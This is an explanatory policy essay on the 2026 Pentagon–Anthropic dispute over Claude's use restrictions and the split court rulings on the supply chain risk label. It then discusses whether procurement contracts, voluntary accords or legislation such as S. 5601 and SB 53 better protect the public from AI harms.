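In the most important test so far, a government buyer wanted to remove limits that the provider wanted to keep. The main record of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, the highest FedRAMP approvals for unclassified work, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

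In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that wording into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

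The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

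On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the two designations in different courts.

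| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Do Anthropic's limits count as a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever the company's motive |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
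| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The two courts disagree less about Anthropic's motives than their rulings suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law before them did not require a bad motive. The courts do disagree about why the government acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court's majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's continued buying from Anthropic through years of public advocacy, according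 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The appeals court split 2–1. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even if those restrictions were lawful and applied in good faith.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request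 because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader ban than the two limits in the court record. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

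### A buyer can also take safeguards away

The sample clauses for the benefits agency use the agency's power as a buyer to add tests, records and limits. The Pentagon used the same power to remove limits, and GSA's March draft would have done something similar for civilian agencies. A rule that lets the buyer's terms override the provider's therefore protects the public only if the buyer wants more safety than the provider does.

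A buyer can test a product thoroughly while insisting on a use that its maker considers unsafe, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use, which is more than most buyers do. Judge Lin used these tests against the government because it never explained in its record why they would miss a hidden fault.

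In the appeals ruling, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulated" its design. If that reading stands, a provider that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, perhaps including refusals that other customers rely on. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

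The Pentagon's business alone did not make Anthropic give way. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic told the court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from legal powers that ordinary customers don't have. Judge Lin allowed the Pentagon to choose another vendor but did not allow it to punish Anthropic.

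By 1 May the department had agreements with eight other vendors, including xAI and Google, for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits sound much like Anthropic's, but Tillipman's analysis of the March wording suggests they differ mainly in that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets.

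### What contracts do not reach

The people an AI system affects are not parties to the contract for it. If the agency's director and the integrator agree on a system that discourages applicants, a mother who gives up on food aid has no breach to complain about, because the system does what they agreed to. A statute can give her a right to an explanation or an appeal that neither party can waive.

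Models that a developer uses only in its own research have no buyer, so no purchase contract covers them. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to announce by 31 December how they will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA reports that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses these dates breaks no promise to a customer. Legislation can cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

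Some sellers can refuse a buyer's terms. Anthropic gave up the largest military customer in the world over two sentences in a contract, so a developer that dislikes an audit clause is unlikely to worry much about losing a $2 million sale. A company that sells only to consumers, or gives its model away, never has to negotiate with a public buyer.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harms that fall on everyone. Suppose the six-person review, which would cost $360,000, would prevent an expected $10 million of harm, spread evenly across the country, by finding that the model helps people attack computer networks. A state with 1% of the population would gain $100,000, less than the review costs, so its benefits agency would have good reason not to buy the review alone. If 20 such agencies shared the cost, each would pay $18,000 for its state's $100,000 gain, but each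 would do better still by letting the other 19 pay. A law can make the developer pay for the review, or make every buyer contribute.

### Whether contracts delay legislation

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, argues that private contract terms reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, they would have taken effect without a hearing or a vote, and people would have felt protected by terms that the company's next chief executive could drop. Gantt contrasts this with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed spying on Americans. Gantt answers the objection that Congress is too dysfunctional to wait for by arguing that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it.

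But when Congress amended the surveillance law in 2008 after further disclosures, the new law was not uniformly stricter, because it also gave the government a new power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Waiting for legislation also leaves people without even weak protection in the meantime.

FedRAMP is evidence against Gantt's claim. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, after eleven years of practice under OMB guidance. That practice did not stop legislators from acting and probably made their work easier, since they could write down a process that agencies and vendors already knew. But the change was slow, and the law covers only the cloud services that federal agencies use, so it does not require a cloud company to protect a private hospital's records.

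Legislation can go further than the purchasing rule that came before it, as it did in US civil rights law. In 1941 President Roosevelt required defence contractors not to discriminate against workers by race. That rule did not satisfy the people who wanted a law, and in 1964 Congress banned such discrimination by private employers generally. In 2025 President Trump revoked the main executive order on discrimination by contractors, but the 1964 Act remains in force.

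Events since February fit both views. The dispute was public, as Gantt's argument requires, and proposals for legislation followed. In September two senators introduced S. 5601. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that it would make large Pentagon AI suppliers report acute national security risks within 72 hours and recertify their security information every 90 days. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that the bill would also have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance for these companies. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits in the annual defence bill. OpenAI says it too backs legislation on the riskiest military uses, although it already has the contract terms it wanted.

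The evidence does not support a general claim that contracts delay legislation. Purchasing rules seem to make it easier to pass laws that tell the government how to buy, and S. 5601 would be another example. They do much less to bring about laws that protect people outside the contract. Gantt's worry is most convincing where terms and results stay secret, because voters cannot press for a law about a problem they never hear of. If the benefits agency publishes its contract and the assistant's failure rate every quarter, a legislator can use the figures to argue for a law.
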